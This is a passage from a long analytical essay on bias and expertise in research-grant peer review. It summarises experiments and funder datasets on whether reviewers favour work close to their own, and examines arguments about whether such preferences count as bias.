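The medical school wanted ideas for research on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces the body's hormones. The university's president emailed an open call, which drew 150 proposals, 72 of them from within the university. Each proposal had a single author, ran to about six pages, and set out a hypothesis or an approach without the detailed plan of a full application. The best 12 won $2,500 each and became the basis for a second call, which offered $1 million in grants. The experiment covered only the first call.

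Boudreau and colleagues invited 180 of the medical school's most published researchers to evaluate the proposals, and 142 took part. About a third had published on endocrine disease. Another third had not, but had written a paper with someone who had. The rest had no link to the subject. The evaluators had 101 publications on average, about ten times as many as the applicants.

Each evaluator scored 15 proposals drawn at random, which produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. They rated each proposal's likely impact "on disease care, patients, or research" from 1 to 10. Evaluators worked alone and did not know who the applicants or the other evaluators were, and applicants did not know who had scored their proposals.

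### Measuring distance with subject headings

The US National Library of Medicine indexes medical papers with a fixed list of subject headings, which had 26,579 entries at the time. Boudreau and colleagues hired a librarian trained in this system to give each proposal about 12 headings, and counted how often each heading appeared on an evaluator's papers. They calculated the intellectual distance between each proposal and each evaluator's papers with the same cosine formula that Wang and Sandström applied to citations.

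Suppose a proposal has the headings "pigeons", "smell" and "homing". An evaluator whose papers carry only the headings "pigeons" (20 times) and "smell" (20 times) is at a distance of 0.18 from it. One whose papers carry only "pigeons" (30 times) and "animal feed" (40 times) is at 0.65. Boudreau and colleagues ranked all the pairs of evaluator and proposal from closest to most distant and used each pair's percentile in the analysis.

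### What random assignment removes

Funders normally send proposals to people who know the subject. If specialists receive the harder or more conventional proposals, their scores will differ from other evaluators' even if closeness has no effect on judgment. In this competition, nobody could send a weak proposal to a specialist or match a favoured idea with a friendly evaluator.

Chance did not determine how close each evaluator was to each proposal, because that depends on their subjects. Some evaluators were far from nearly everything, and they might also have been unusually generous. Boudreau and colleagues therefore estimated

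score<sub>ij</sub> = *d<sub>i</sub>* + *q<sub>j</sub>* + *b* × distance<sub>ij</sub> + error<sub>ij</sub>

for evaluator *i* and proposal *j*. The constant *d<sub>i</sub>* absorbs how generous the evaluator is, and *q<sub>j</sub>* absorbs how good the proposal is.

Suppose, for example, that a pigeon biologist gives 4 to a proposal on pigeons and 5 to one on seals, while a seal biologist gives them 7 and 6. The seal biologist scores two points higher on average, and the two proposals have the same average score, but each evaluator scores the proposal on her own subject one point lower than the other proposal. Neither a strict evaluator nor a weak proposal could produce this pattern, so the researchers did not need to know which proposals were good.

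### About one point on a ten-point scale

Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. On the finer measure, scores were a further 1.10 points higher for the most distant pairs than for the closest. That difference is large compared with the standard deviation of 1.7 points that remained after Boudreau and colleagues removed differences between proposals and between evaluators. When they also adjusted for each evaluator's generosity, as in the equation above, the 1.10-point estimate fell to 0.86, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.5.

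These figures compare the two extremes of the scale. Scores rose steadily with distance, so an evaluator at the 75th percentile of distance would give about 0.4 points more than one at the 25th. That difference could still decide who wins when many proposals have similar average scores. When Boudreau and colleagues let the effect vary by evaluator, they estimated that nearly all evaluators gave lower scores to closer work.

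Boudreau and colleagues then reranked the proposals using only the score from each proposal's closest evaluator. Proposals moved by 31.8 places on average. But as they explain in a footnote, the new ranking used one score per proposal, whereas the original averaged all the scores. Differences between proposals accounted for only about 26 per cent of the variance in scores. At that level of reliability, if scores follow a bell curve, using one randomly chosen evaluator per proposal would move the typical proposal by roughly 32 places. The shift is therefore weak evidence that expertise changes the rankings.

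Boudreau and colleagues tried to separate expertise from chance by adjusting the closest evaluators' scores for distance and for each evaluator's general strictness. If the two rankings differed by chance, the adjustment should have made them more alike. Among the best proposals, it made them differ more, and the researchers concluded that experts were detecting subtle differences in quality. However, the adjustment does not remove an evaluator's preference for particular approaches, which could also have made the rankings differ more.

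### Lower scores for the most novel proposals

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of subject headings that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, format and the applicant's publication record. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

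This finding does not rest on random assignment. As Boudreau points out in his 2026 review, nobody can change how novel a proposal is without changing its content, so the most novel ideas may have been worse. The finding also comes from only 689 of the scores, all given to applicants from within the university. If evaluators did underrate novel work, a new school of thought would suffer no matter who reviewed it. Close and distant evaluators did not differ detectably in how they treated novelty, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a difference of a point or more.

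### Self-interest, noise or noticing more faults

Boudreau and colleagues compared three explanations for the effect of distance. One is private interest. An evaluator might raise the scores of work in her own area to bring it money and attention, or lower them to hold back competitors. Another is noise. Evaluators who know less about a subject make larger errors, so their scores should be more scattered but have the same average. If uncertainty also makes them cautious, their scores should be lower.

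The third explanation draws on bounded rationality, the idea that people judge with limited knowledge and attention. Specialists notice more about a proposal than outsiders do, and what outsiders miss tends to be its faults. This is plausible because applicants emphasize a proposal's strengths and leave readers to find its weaknesses. An outsider may accept that plugging pigeons' nostrils will show whether they navigate by smell, while a pigeon biologist may worry that the birds will fly badly because they cannot breathe normally.

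Closer experts gave lower scores, which counts against the explanations that evaluators promote their own area or are cautious about unfamiliar work. Noise alone cannot explain the result either, since average scores differed with distance and their scatter did not change significantly. Evaluators could also score close work lower to hold back competitors, but Boudreau and colleagues argued that such rivalry should appear mainly when evaluator and proposal were very close, whereas scores changed steadily across the whole range of distances. They also found no sign that the effect depended on the evaluator's seniority or was stronger for close work that was also novel.

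The case against rivalry is the weakest of these, because competition might fade gradually as subjects diverge, and the estimates for seniority and novelty were imprecise. The third explanation fits all the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. The analysis used scores and did not check whether closer evaluators had identified more faults, and nobody followed up the proposals to find out whether the closer evaluators' low scores were more accurate.

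To explain why better knowledge lowers the average score, Boudreau and colleagues also have to assume that hidden faults outnumber hidden merits. That assumption may hold for short, optimistic proposals but fail for finished papers, where a specialist can appreciate a difficult experiment done well.

### When reviewers can see who applied

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary grant review. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications to an unnamed funder. Two reviewers assessed each application separately, knowing who had applied. They scored its merit from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and rated their own expertise on a similar scale.

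Reviewers who called themselves more expert gave worse scores. The difference was 0.84 points across the whole range of expertise, compared with a standard deviation of 0.98 for the scores. But about nine in ten reviewers rated their expertise between 1 and 2, and over that range the difference was only about 0.28 points.

This study's agreement with the medical-school experiment is encouraging because the setting was so different, but its design is much weaker. The organisers chose reviewers for their expertise instead of assigning them at random. Reviewers also rated their own expertise as part of the review, so finding many faults may have made them feel more expert.

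The estimated drop in scores with expertise was more than four times as large when the reviewer and applicant were both junior as when both were senior. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may let what they know of an applicant's record offset the weaknesses they find. This could be good judgment or a favour to established colleagues, depending on how accurate that knowledge is.

Two of their results fit poorly with the idea that experts simply see real faults. Experts' scores varied more than other reviewers' scores, and pairs of experts agreed no better than other pairs about which applications deserved funding. For the top 15 per cent of applications, both reviewers gave a fundable score in 33 per cent of cases when their combined expertise was high and 35 per cent when it was lower. Experts may notice different faults, or disagree about which ones matter.

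A larger study found the opposite pattern, with closer experts rating proposals more favourably on average. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, examined 16,636 evaluations at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mainly medical research. They used a language model to compare each proposal with the evaluator's publications, and classed evaluators in the closest quarter of pairs as experts. Experts gave an average score of 2.85 and other evaluators 3.01, on a five-rank scale where 1 is best.

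Funded proposals that experts had evaluated later produced fewer publications and citations, on average, than those that non-experts had evaluated. This doesn't support the suspicion that experts had received better proposals, which was possible because the foundation's staff matched proposals to evaluators. Franzoni and colleagues found that experts were fairly accurate when they gave low scores but often overrated the proposals they liked. They suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own area, look for evidence that supports their beliefs or deliberately promote their area, but they did not test these explanations.

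However, only the experts' scores clearly predicted a project's results. After adjustment for field and year, a score one rank worse from an expert was associated with 44 per cent fewer citations. The experts could therefore tell better projects from worse ones in their own area and still be too generous to the area as a whole.

Knowing the applicants' names does not fully explain why these experts were generous, because the reviewers Gallo and colleagues studied also knew who had applied. The Danish evaluators may have been generous because they sat on committees, usually for two to seven years, and helped decide how the money was divided. This gave them more opportunity to build up their own areas than someone who reviewed a single application by post. But the two studies also measured expertise differently, and neither assigned reviewers at random.

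In 2015, Wang and Sandström reported a mixture of both patterns in the Swedish infection-biology competition. In the first round, 14 referees reduced the 57 applications to 28. Distance made no visible difference, but applicants with more highly cited papers did better. Nine foreign referees then chose the nine winners. Six winners worked on topics close to those of at least one referee, two were far from every referee in what they cited, and one fell in between.

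Wang and Sandström suggest that referees support familiar work and are lenient towards work they know little about. They recommend choosing referees who are neither very close to the applicants nor very far from them. The competition they studied was too small to support that advice. The data also show only who won, so we can't compare a close referee's score with a distant one's for the same proposal, as we can in the medical-school experiment.

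### What 52 experiments add

In a 2026 review, Boudreau examined 52 published experiments at journals, conferences and funders and concluded that a reviewer's identity and expertise affect judgments more than procedures do. He uses "identity" to mean mainly what reviewers know and how their training leads them to interpret what they read. Paying reviewers or shortening their deadlines changed how many agreed to review or how quickly they finished, but had little effect on what they recommended. Training and feedback programmes did not clearly improve reviews.

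Changing who reviewed had larger effects in some trials. At a Spanish medical journal, manuscripts improved more when a statistician joined the usual reviewers. At three journals in the BMJ group, inviting a librarian who specialised in literature searches raised the first-decision rejection rate by 13.8 percentage points. But these trials added a reviewer instead of replacing one, so extra scrutiny may explain part of the effect.

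Among the trials of reviewer expertise that Boudreau discusses, only his own 2016 study varied how close evaluators were to a proposal's subject. His review therefore supports the broad claim that the choice of reviewer matters, but it adds no independent evidence that closer reviewers are harsher. He also stresses that the 2016 study measured individual judgments and did not examine how a committee would combine or overrule them.

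Boudreau's broad claim is compatible with cognitive particularism. If reviewers interpret the same proposal differently because of their training, members of rival schools should often disagree about it. He expects such systematic disagreement near the frontier of knowledge and does not regard it as evidence of bias.

### Closeness of topic is not closeness of school

The experiment is good evidence against the simple idea that reviewers favour whatever resembles their own work. It is much weaker evidence about whether they favour their own school of thought, because a proposal to confirm the smell theory of pigeon navigation and one to refute it could receive the same subject headings. An evaluator who supports the smell theory would then count as equally close to both.

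The objection came up soon after the first version of the study appeared, in a reader's comment on *Evaluating New Ideas* (Foss, 2014), a blog post about the result. The reader wrote that at journals, members of tightly defined schools support one another's work in cases where closely related outsiders might reject it. Boudreau replied in 2016 that such group loyalties were popular explanations, but he had yet to see "proof positive evidence" for them. Two years later, the *PLOS ONE* study provided some evidence, though not proof.

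Evaluators could also have favoured their own school of thought without affecting the main result. Suppose an evaluator takes one point off every proposal on her own topic for the faults she notices, then adds a point for allies and takes off another for rivals. Allies end up with the score an outsider would have given them, and rivals score two points lower. If the two camps are equally common, the average for her topic is one point lower, just as it would be if she had no loyalties, and that is about what Boudreau and colleagues found.

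Such partisanship should make close evaluators' scores more scattered, and Boudreau and colleagues tested for this. With a standard deviation of 1.7, a one-point bonus and penalty would make the most distant evaluators' scores about 14 per cent less scattered than the closest evaluators'. The researchers estimated that they were 21 per cent less scattered, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 54 per cent less to 12 per cent more. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data neither support nor exclude partisanship of this size. Research on endocrine disease also may not have had rival camps.

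Because applicants were anonymous, favour towards friends could hardly affect the scores, so the experiment is a clean test in that respect. But anonymity may have hidden applicants' schools of thought. Reviewers often know an applicant's school from the name, and six pages on a new idea may not reveal it.

The evaluators also never met, so nobody could defer to a specialist or challenge one. If a panel simply averages its members' scores, topics that attract specialist reviewers will be at a disadvantage. The panel chair in Lamont's study may have been describing this effect in saying that fewer Middle East proposals succeeded when more Middle East specialists were present.

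### An experiment that could separate the two

To separate topic from school of thought, researchers would need to choose a field with recognised camps, ask reviewers beforehand where they stand on its disputes, and then write proposals in pairs. In the pigeon example, both proposals might track the same birds with the same tags on the same budget, but one would test a prediction of the smell theory and the other a prediction of the magnetic theory. Other pairs would cover different topics on which the camps also disagree, such as how seabirds find their nests.

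Reviewers from both camps would receive a random selection, with no more than one version from each pair. The analysis would extend the equation that Boudreau and colleagues used:

score<sub>ij</sub> = *d<sub>i</sub>* + *q<sub>j</sub>* + *t* × topic<sub>ij</sub> + *s* × school<sub>ij</sub> + error<sub>ij</sub>

Here topic<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the reviewer works on the proposal's topic and 0 otherwise, and school<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the proposal starts from her camp's theory and 0 otherwise. The medical-school result suggests that *t* is negative, while cognitive particularism predicts that *s* is positive. The two versions of a proposal would not have to be equally good, because both camps would score both versions. Using both camps would also avoid the main weakness of Mahoney's experiment, which used reviewers from only one side.

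Such a study could be done with only sixty reviewers, each scoring six proposals. With a standard deviation of 1.7, about 180 scores from allies and 180 from rivals would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference. Separate scores for soundness and significance would help to show whether reviewers distrust the other camp's methods or find its questions dull. Planting the same minor error in both versions would show whether reviewers look harder for faults in rivals' work.

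In his review, Boudreau objects to any design of this kind, arguing that a reviewer's expertise, methods and tastes develop together, so researchers cannot vary one while holding the others fixed. Researchers cannot assign a biologist to a school of thought at random, but they can randomly assign which theory the proposal she reviews supports. They can also recruit reviewers from the two camps who have published on the same topics with the same techniques.

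Even this experiment could not show which camp was right, because nobody would carry out the invented proposals. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered a trial that addresses this problem by comparing reviewers' predictions about biomedical projects with what the projects achieved. Reviewers would be randomly assigned projects that were or were not close to their expertise. Franzoni planned to collect at least 490 evaluations between December 2025 and February 2026. Like the medical-school experiment, the trial varies only how closely a project's content matches the reviewer's publications. If reviewers also stated their positions on disputed questions, the design could test whether they overestimate projects from their own school of thought.

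## British and Norwegian funders: what large datasets show

Experiments on grant review are still few and small, but funders keep records of thousands of real funding decisions. In *Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process*, Banal-Estañol, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) to study whether panels favour applicants who resemble their members. The EPSRC took over much of the work of the council whose committees Travis and Collins had observed.

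### One council, 7,189 applications

At the EPSRC, panels of about ten people, mostly academics, rank the applications using outside reviewers' reports. Applicants don't know in advance who will be on the panel. Banal-Estañol and colleagues studied 7,189 applications from 2000 to 2007, each from a team with at least one engineer from one of 39 major British universities. About 30 per cent won funding. The records included the outcome and the names of the applicants and panel members, but not the scores.

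Banal-Estañol and colleagues used a classification that sorts journals into four categories, from applied technology to basic science. They measured how applied a person's research was by the share of her papers from the previous five years that had appeared in the applied-technology category. They calculated this for each team of applicants and each panel, and called the more applied half of the panels "applied" and the other half "basic". They then estimated how the applicants' orientation affected their chances with each type of panel, holding constant their citations, their experience of applying, the sum they requested and several other factors. They made similar comparisons for four other traits.

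The table gives the change in an application's chance of success, in percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of panel didn't matter.

| Applicants' trait | Panels that share the trait more | Other panels | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More applied research (by one standard deviation) | −0.3 | −2.4 | 0.04 |
| More citations (by one standard deviation) | +2.8 | +0.6 | 0.06 |
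| More women on the team (by one standard deviation) | −0.3 | −1.8 | 0.09 |
| A team member of Asian origin | −2.9 | −4.4 | 0.37 |
| A university in the elite Russell Group | +3.0 | +3.4 | 0.40 |

Panels with highly cited members gave more weight to applicants' citations, and panels with few women judged teams with more women more harshly. Either difference could be due to chance.

### Basic panels were harder on applied applicants

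With a basic panel, a team that had published only in applied-technology journals was about 7.6 percentage points less likely to succeed than a similar team that had published nothing in them. With an applied panel, the gap was only 1 point and could easily be due to chance.

Of the five traits, orientation comes closest to cognitive particularism. Basic and applied researchers may accept the same theories but disagree about what a good project should achieve. The result is compatible with the randomized experiment in which experts gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, because basic and applied researchers can work on the same subject.

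Applied panels, however, did not favour applied applicants, as they should have if everyone preferred their own kind of research. The way panels were labelled may partly explain this. A panel counted as applied if more than about 13 per cent of its members' papers were in applied-technology journals, so many "applied" panels must have consisted largely of people who published elsewhere. The applied applications may also have been weaker. Banal-Estañol and colleagues point out that if applied teams go on to produce less, the basic panels were right and the applied panels too lenient. They had no data on what the funded projects achieved, and deliberately avoided the word "bias".

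The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. Among five traits tested, one p-value of 0.04 is not very surprising. When Banal-Estañol and colleagues analysed all the panels together and let only the effect of orientation differ between the two types, the difference was no longer statistically significant. When they used the lead applicant's orientation instead of the team's, the p-value was 0.10.

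Banal-Estañol and colleagues explain their results with two theories from social psychology, that people think well of those in their own social category and that they like those who resemble them. On either theory, a basic researcher might mark down an applied engineer even if the proposal met all the reviewer's standards. Under cognitive particularism, the problem is the standards themselves. The reviewer may sincerely think that a cheaper way to make a known alloy adds little to knowledge. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a record of who won funding.

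Institutional particularism seems to have been weak at the EPSRC. Nearly a quarter of applications came from a team with a colleague at a panel member's university, and this raised the chance of success by only 0.8 percentage points. That is well within the range of random variation, although the estimate is also compatible with an advantage of up to about 3 points. Having a PhD from a panel member's university made no difference. Banal-Estañol and colleagues attribute this to the council's rule that members with a conflict of interest leave the meeting, although a similar rule had not prevented a bonus in Sweden.

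### Comparing reviewers of the same application

EPSRC staff choose panel members who know the subjects they will discuss, so applications are not assigned to panels at random, and an applied team that comes before a basic panel may be unusual. Suppose engineers who build tracking tags for pigeons apply for money to study how the birds sense magnetic fields. Staff would probably send the application to basic researchers, who might reject it because the engineers have never done such work. In the data, this would look like a basic panel penalising an applied team. Staff also choose the outside reviewers, so a basic panel might be following harsh reports from basic researchers.

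*Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026) avoided this problem by studying individual scores. It covered all 37,073 applications from 2019 to 2023 to the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research in every field. About four panel members scored each application before the panel met. The study compared the scores for the same application and adjusted for each reviewer's generosity, as Boudreau and colleagues had in their experiment. In the first stage, reviewers who shared both the applicant's citizenship and country of work scored the project 0.16 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than reviewers who shared neither. Reviewers of the same gender as the applicant scored it 0.02 points higher than reviewers of the other gender.

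Detecting an effect as small as 0.02 points took about 155,000 scores, roughly seventy times as many as the medical-school experiment had. The stakes were also much higher, because an ERC grant can be worth €2.5 million.

Compatriots may have similar training, so the higher scores could reflect a preference for similar research. To test this, Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub compared each proposal's title and abstract with the reviewer's 20 most-cited papers. They also checked whether the applicant and reviewer had published together or shared a co-author, and whether the proposal was on the reviewer's usual topic. Adjusting for each of these separately left the compatriots' bonus almost unchanged, so the bonus seems unlikely to come mainly from a preference for similar research. But these measures, like the subject headings and co-authorship distances in the earlier studies, could miss a shared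 school of thought.

Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub could not compare panels' decisions in the same way, because each application received only one decision at each stage. One more panel member who shared the applicant's citizenship and country of work was associated with a chance of funding 1 percentage point higher, where the average was 14 per cent. However, panels with more such members may have received better applications. The researchers suggest that funders randomly assign proposals to independent sub-panels with different kinds of members. If the EPSRC did this with basic and applied sub-panels, it could find out how much an applied team's chances depend on the panel.

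### Do similar reviewers agree more?

A Norwegian project compared reviewers with each other instead of with applicants. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2025) published their questions, predictions and methods in *Registered report protocol* before analysing the data. With so many reviews, even trivial differences become statistically significant, and researchers could otherwise report only those that fit their theory. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers corrected an error in their code and added some comparisons between research areas, but otherwise made only minor changes to the plan. Of their 15 predictions, four were correct, seven produced no significant result and four had the direction of the effect wrong.

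The data covered 134,991 reviews from 2013 to 2024 at the Research Council of Norway, the Norwegian Cancer Society and two foundations, Dam and the Kavli Trust. Hesselberg and colleagues removed incomplete records and applications with fewer than two comparable reviews, which left 89,284 reviews, 84 per cent of them from the Research Council. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. The researchers measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score from reviewers with the same role. If three reviewers give 4, 5 and 6, for example, their distances are 1, 0 and 1. The average distance was 0.57 points.

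Reviewers agreed slightly more when they were similar in gender or age. Groups of a single gender disagreed about 2 per cent less than evenly mixed ones, and disagreement was about 1 per cent higher when the spread of reviewers' ages was one standard deviation wider. Both results matched the predictions, but they are too small to matter much to an applicant. The data covered no other similarities between reviewers, including their schools of thought.

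The largest effect was that outside experts' scores were 0.09 points further from the average than those of panel members who had reviewed applications in depth, a difference equal to 15 per cent of the average distance. The experts' scores were also about 0.06 points further from the average than those of ordinary panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected the opposite, that outside experts, whom funders choose for their knowledge of the subject, would agree more than panel members do. The experts may have disagreed because they belonged to rival schools, but they may also have noticed different faults, or funders may have sent them the hardest applications.

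Other factors had smaller effects. Reviewers with more responsibility for an application disagreed 6 per cent less than ordinary panel members. Disagreement was higher in the humanities than in mathematics and the natural sciences, by 13 per cent of the average, though this may be due more to how the Research Council runs its humanities panels than to the subjects. Disagreement fell by about 12 per cent over ten years. The size of the grant and the share of young reviewers had no clear effect.

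Hesselberg and colleagues also calculated where the variation in disagreement came from. Lasting differences between reviewers accounted for only 3 per cent and differences between applications for 24 per cent, while 55 per cent remained unexplained. They concluded that reviewers' stable traits, such as strictness, play only a small part.

Schools of thought could still affect scores. Suppose two biologists from the smell camp each give a magnetic proposal a 3, and two from the magnetic camp each give it a 5. Every score is one point from the average, so no reviewer stands out, and the calculation attributes the disagreement to the application. Loyalty to a school could therefore account for some of the 24 per cent and some of the unexplained part.

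### Agreement among reviewers is not favour for applicants

The Norwegian protocol uses the "matching hypothesis" to connect agreement with favouritism. If reviewers give higher scores to applicants like themselves, reviewers who resemble each other will favour the same applicants and therefore agree more. But similar reviewers may also agree for other reasons. Two women who trained in the same department may apply the same standards to every proposal without favouring women. To detect favouritism, researchers have to compare scores with applicants' traits, but the Norwegian analysis did not include applicants' gender or age.

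Agreement can also be highest when favouritism does the most harm. If three biologists from the smell camp each mark a magnetic proposal one point too low, they agree, and the average is one point too low. If a magnetic biologist who marks it one point too high replaces one of them, the reviewers disagree, but the average is only a third of a point too low.

Even when favouritism increases disagreement, the increase may be tiny. Suppose two reviewers score each application, and their scores vary randomly along a bell curve, with the Norwegian average distance of 0.57 between them. If each reviewer adds 0.2 points for applicants of their own gender, a man and a woman will disagree only about 1 per cent more than two reviewers of the same gender, because the bonus is small compared with the random variation. A bonus of about 0.3 points would explain the 2 per cent difference in the Norwegian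 data, but the difference could equally arise without favouritism if reviewers of the same gender have slightly more similar standards.

### Do closer evaluators make better decisions?

Whether it is harmful for reviewers to favour similar work depends partly on how well they judge it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Cognitive Proximity Leads to Higher Evaluation Decision Quality*, studied this at Beijing Innofund, a city government fund for small technology companies. The fund assigns proposals to evaluators at random, which is rare among funders. Zhang and colleagues used 923 ratings of 772 proposals by 35 academics from 2017, and classed each proposal as inside the evaluator's field, at its edge or outside it.

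They measured decision quality by the evaluator's own confidence in the rating, from 1 ("entirely unsure") to 6 ("entirely sure"), and concluded that quality was highest at a moderate distance. Their main estimates imply that evaluators were about 14 per cent more confident at the edge of their field than outside it, and about 3 per cent less confident inside it than at the edge. The evidence for a peak in the middle is weak. The bend in the curve was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the drop at the close end is not obvious. A good fit is also not evidence for the curve's shape, because with only three levels of closeness, a curve of this kind can fit any pattern of averages exactly.

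Confidence is also a poor measure of quality when the concern is favouritism, because a reviewer who overrates work from her own school may be very sure of her judgment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that familiarity may lead evaluators to overestimate their accuracy. The fund also supported companies' projects, so the results may not apply to academic research.

Checking what the projects achieved is more informative, and Franzoni and colleagues did this at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Specialists' scores predicted results best and had more influence on which projects won. Evaluators who had published in *Science* or *Nature* also had more influence than others, but their scores did not predict results any better.

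Li studied the same question at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. According to Kellogg Insight's *When the experts are biased*, she used more than 100,000 applications and counted how many members of each review committee did work related to the applicant's. Banal-Estañol and colleagues explain that she measured relatedness by citations between committee members and the applicant, and that it raised the applicant's chances of winning. To judge the quality of both rejected and funded applications, Li looked at how well later articles with similar titles had done, as Franzoni and colleagues describe. This measure is rough, but it doesn't rely on funded projects alone.

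*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) concluded that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefit of their knowledge was at least as large as the harm from their bias. Li's measure relies on citations, which connect rivals as well as allies, so it doesn't isolate schools of thought.

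## Is preferring similar work a bias? The case for the reviewers

Li counts it as bias when reviewers favour their own area for reasons unrelated to quality. But a reviewer may favour it because she thinks the work is better. *Favouritism and Peer Review*, a 2009 post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, argues that academics choose their topics and methods partly because they judge them to be the most valuable, so even entirely fair reviewers would rate similar work highly.

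### A reason and the story behind it

The blogger was responding to remarks by Lamont's panelists, such as the anthropologist who was charmed by songbirds on a trip to Tucson. The blogger writes that it would be "insane" to treat one person's pleasant trip as a reason to fund research. But the anthropologist may have meant that the trip made her notice that songbirds had been worth studying all along. Her reason for funding the research would then be the value of studying songbirds, and the trip would only explain how she came to see it.

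Another panelist connected her opposition to a proposal on Viagra with being a lesbian. She believed that medical research focused too much on men. If she was right, anyone would have a reason to spend the money elsewhere, and her experience had only made her quicker to notice the imbalance. The blogger accepts that her experience could also have made her oversensitive.

So a funder who finds that bird-trackers prefer tracking proposals doesn't yet know whether they prefer tracking because it is their own method or took it up because it works. But how a reviewer came to a belief still affects how far others should trust her. If the anthropologist would have been just as enthusiastic about lizards after a different trip, the panel can learn little from her enthusiasm about which animal's study deserves the money.

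### The argument in steps

The blogger's argument can be set out as three premises and two conclusions, though the post leaves premises 2 and 3 unstated.

1. Researchers choose their topics and methods at least partly because they judge them better than the alternatives.
2. They still hold those judgments when they review.
3. A fair reviewer scores a proposal according to her honest judgment of its merit.
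4. Fair reviewers will therefore tend to score work like their own above other work.
5. So this tendency does not, by itself, show that reviewers are unfair.

**Premise 1** doesn't need to be true of every choice. Suppose a student compares two equally good methods. Her estimate of each contains a random error with standard deviation σ, and she adopts whichever looks better. On average, she will rate her chosen method above the other by 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. If σ is half a point on a ten-point scale, the gap is 0.56 points. She has favoured nobody, which supports the blogger. But the whole gap is a mistake, because the option that looks best tends to be one she has overrated.

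People also enter fields because of their training, their supervisor or chance. Boudreau describes expertise as the product of long investments in particular methods and data, in which early steps shape later ones. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, followed 3.7 million authors of computer-science papers and found 918,862 moves between the field's three main areas. Mid-career researchers were the most likely to move into AI, while early-career researchers tended to stay where they had trained. The moves suggest that many researchers do compare areas and choose between them, although some may have followed money or fashion, and those who stayed may never have made the comparison.

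A student might join a laboratory because it has the only free place. If she prefers its methods ten years later, she probably learned to prefer them there. She could still be right, since training also teaches people what a method can do. But if the free place had been in the laboratory next door, she might now defend that laboratory's methods just as sincerely, so a panel that knew this should give her preference less weight.

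**Premise 2**, that researchers still believe in what they chose, is mostly plausible, but they have strong motives to keep believing in it. Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), a draft of her study, points out how much reviewers have invested in their specialities, from graduate school to setting up a laboratory. She quotes a reviewer who warned applicants that someone in neurotoxicology might think, "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." The blogger concedes that some motivated reasoning is likely. Familiarity can also have the opposite effect. In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, experts gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, perhaps because they noticed more faults.

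**Premise 3** equates fairness with honest judgment. Many of Lamont's panelists thought fairness meant judging a proposal by the standards of the applicant's field. The merit of a method also differs from the merit of one more project that uses it. A biologist may think tracking is the best way to study navigation and still see that a twentieth tracking study would add less than a first good laboratory test. A reviewer who scores proposals by what she would do herself can miss this.

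Even if all three premises hold, they excuse only some preferences. The blogger is right that it can't be favouritism to prefer a sound method to a magic 8-ball, a toy that answers questions at random, but reviewers rarely face such a choice. Schools of thought usually disagree about work that is at least respectable, and Boudreau concludes that peer review is better at rejecting poor submissions than at ranking good ones.

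The blogger offers a test for these harder cases. Nobody can work on everything worthwhile, so a fair-minded academic should be able to name other topics and methods that she considers roughly as good as her own, and be just as receptive to proposals involving them. She may still mark down work she considers worthless, provided that opinion is reasonable. The test would detect a reviewer who gives her own method an extra point over one she admits is equally good, but not a reviewer who sincerely believes that no other method is nearly as good.

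### Two honest reviewers

Suppose two biologists, Ruth and Daniel, review proposals on how pigeons navigate. Ruth tracks wild birds with satellite tags. She has seen several laboratory findings fail outdoors, and thinks caged birds reveal little about birds in flight. Daniel tests captive birds in artificial magnetic fields. He has seen a celebrated field result disappear once somebody allowed for the wind, and thinks too much varies outdoors for a field study to establish a cause.

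Ruth and Daniel receive two equally well-planned proposals, one for tracking and one for laboratory work, and the funder can afford only one. Ruth gives the tracking proposal 8 and the laboratory proposal 6, and Daniel reverses those scores. Neither knows the applicants, and both can defend their scores with evidence.

The two proposals tie at 7, so a third reviewer decides. If she is a tracker who scores as Ruth does, the tracking proposal wins 7.3 to 6.7. If she works in a laboratory and scores as Daniel does, it loses by the same margin.

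If the funder draws three such reviewers at random from a large pool in which 70 per cent are trackers, trackers will have a majority on 78 per cent of panels. If 90 per cent are trackers, that rises to 97 per cent. So when each panel can fund only one of two such proposals, the less common method wins less often than its share of the pool would imply.

With a single reviewer, the editor or funder effectively decides the outcome by choosing whom to ask. For *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, Lee and Schunn (2011) surveyed 25 general philosophy journals and heard from 17 editors. About 63 per cent said they sometimes made decisions based on one review. Half said they considered choosing reviewers whose views opposed the author's, and 38 per cent considered choosing reviewers who differed from one another.

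### Sincere judgments can be wrong in the same direction

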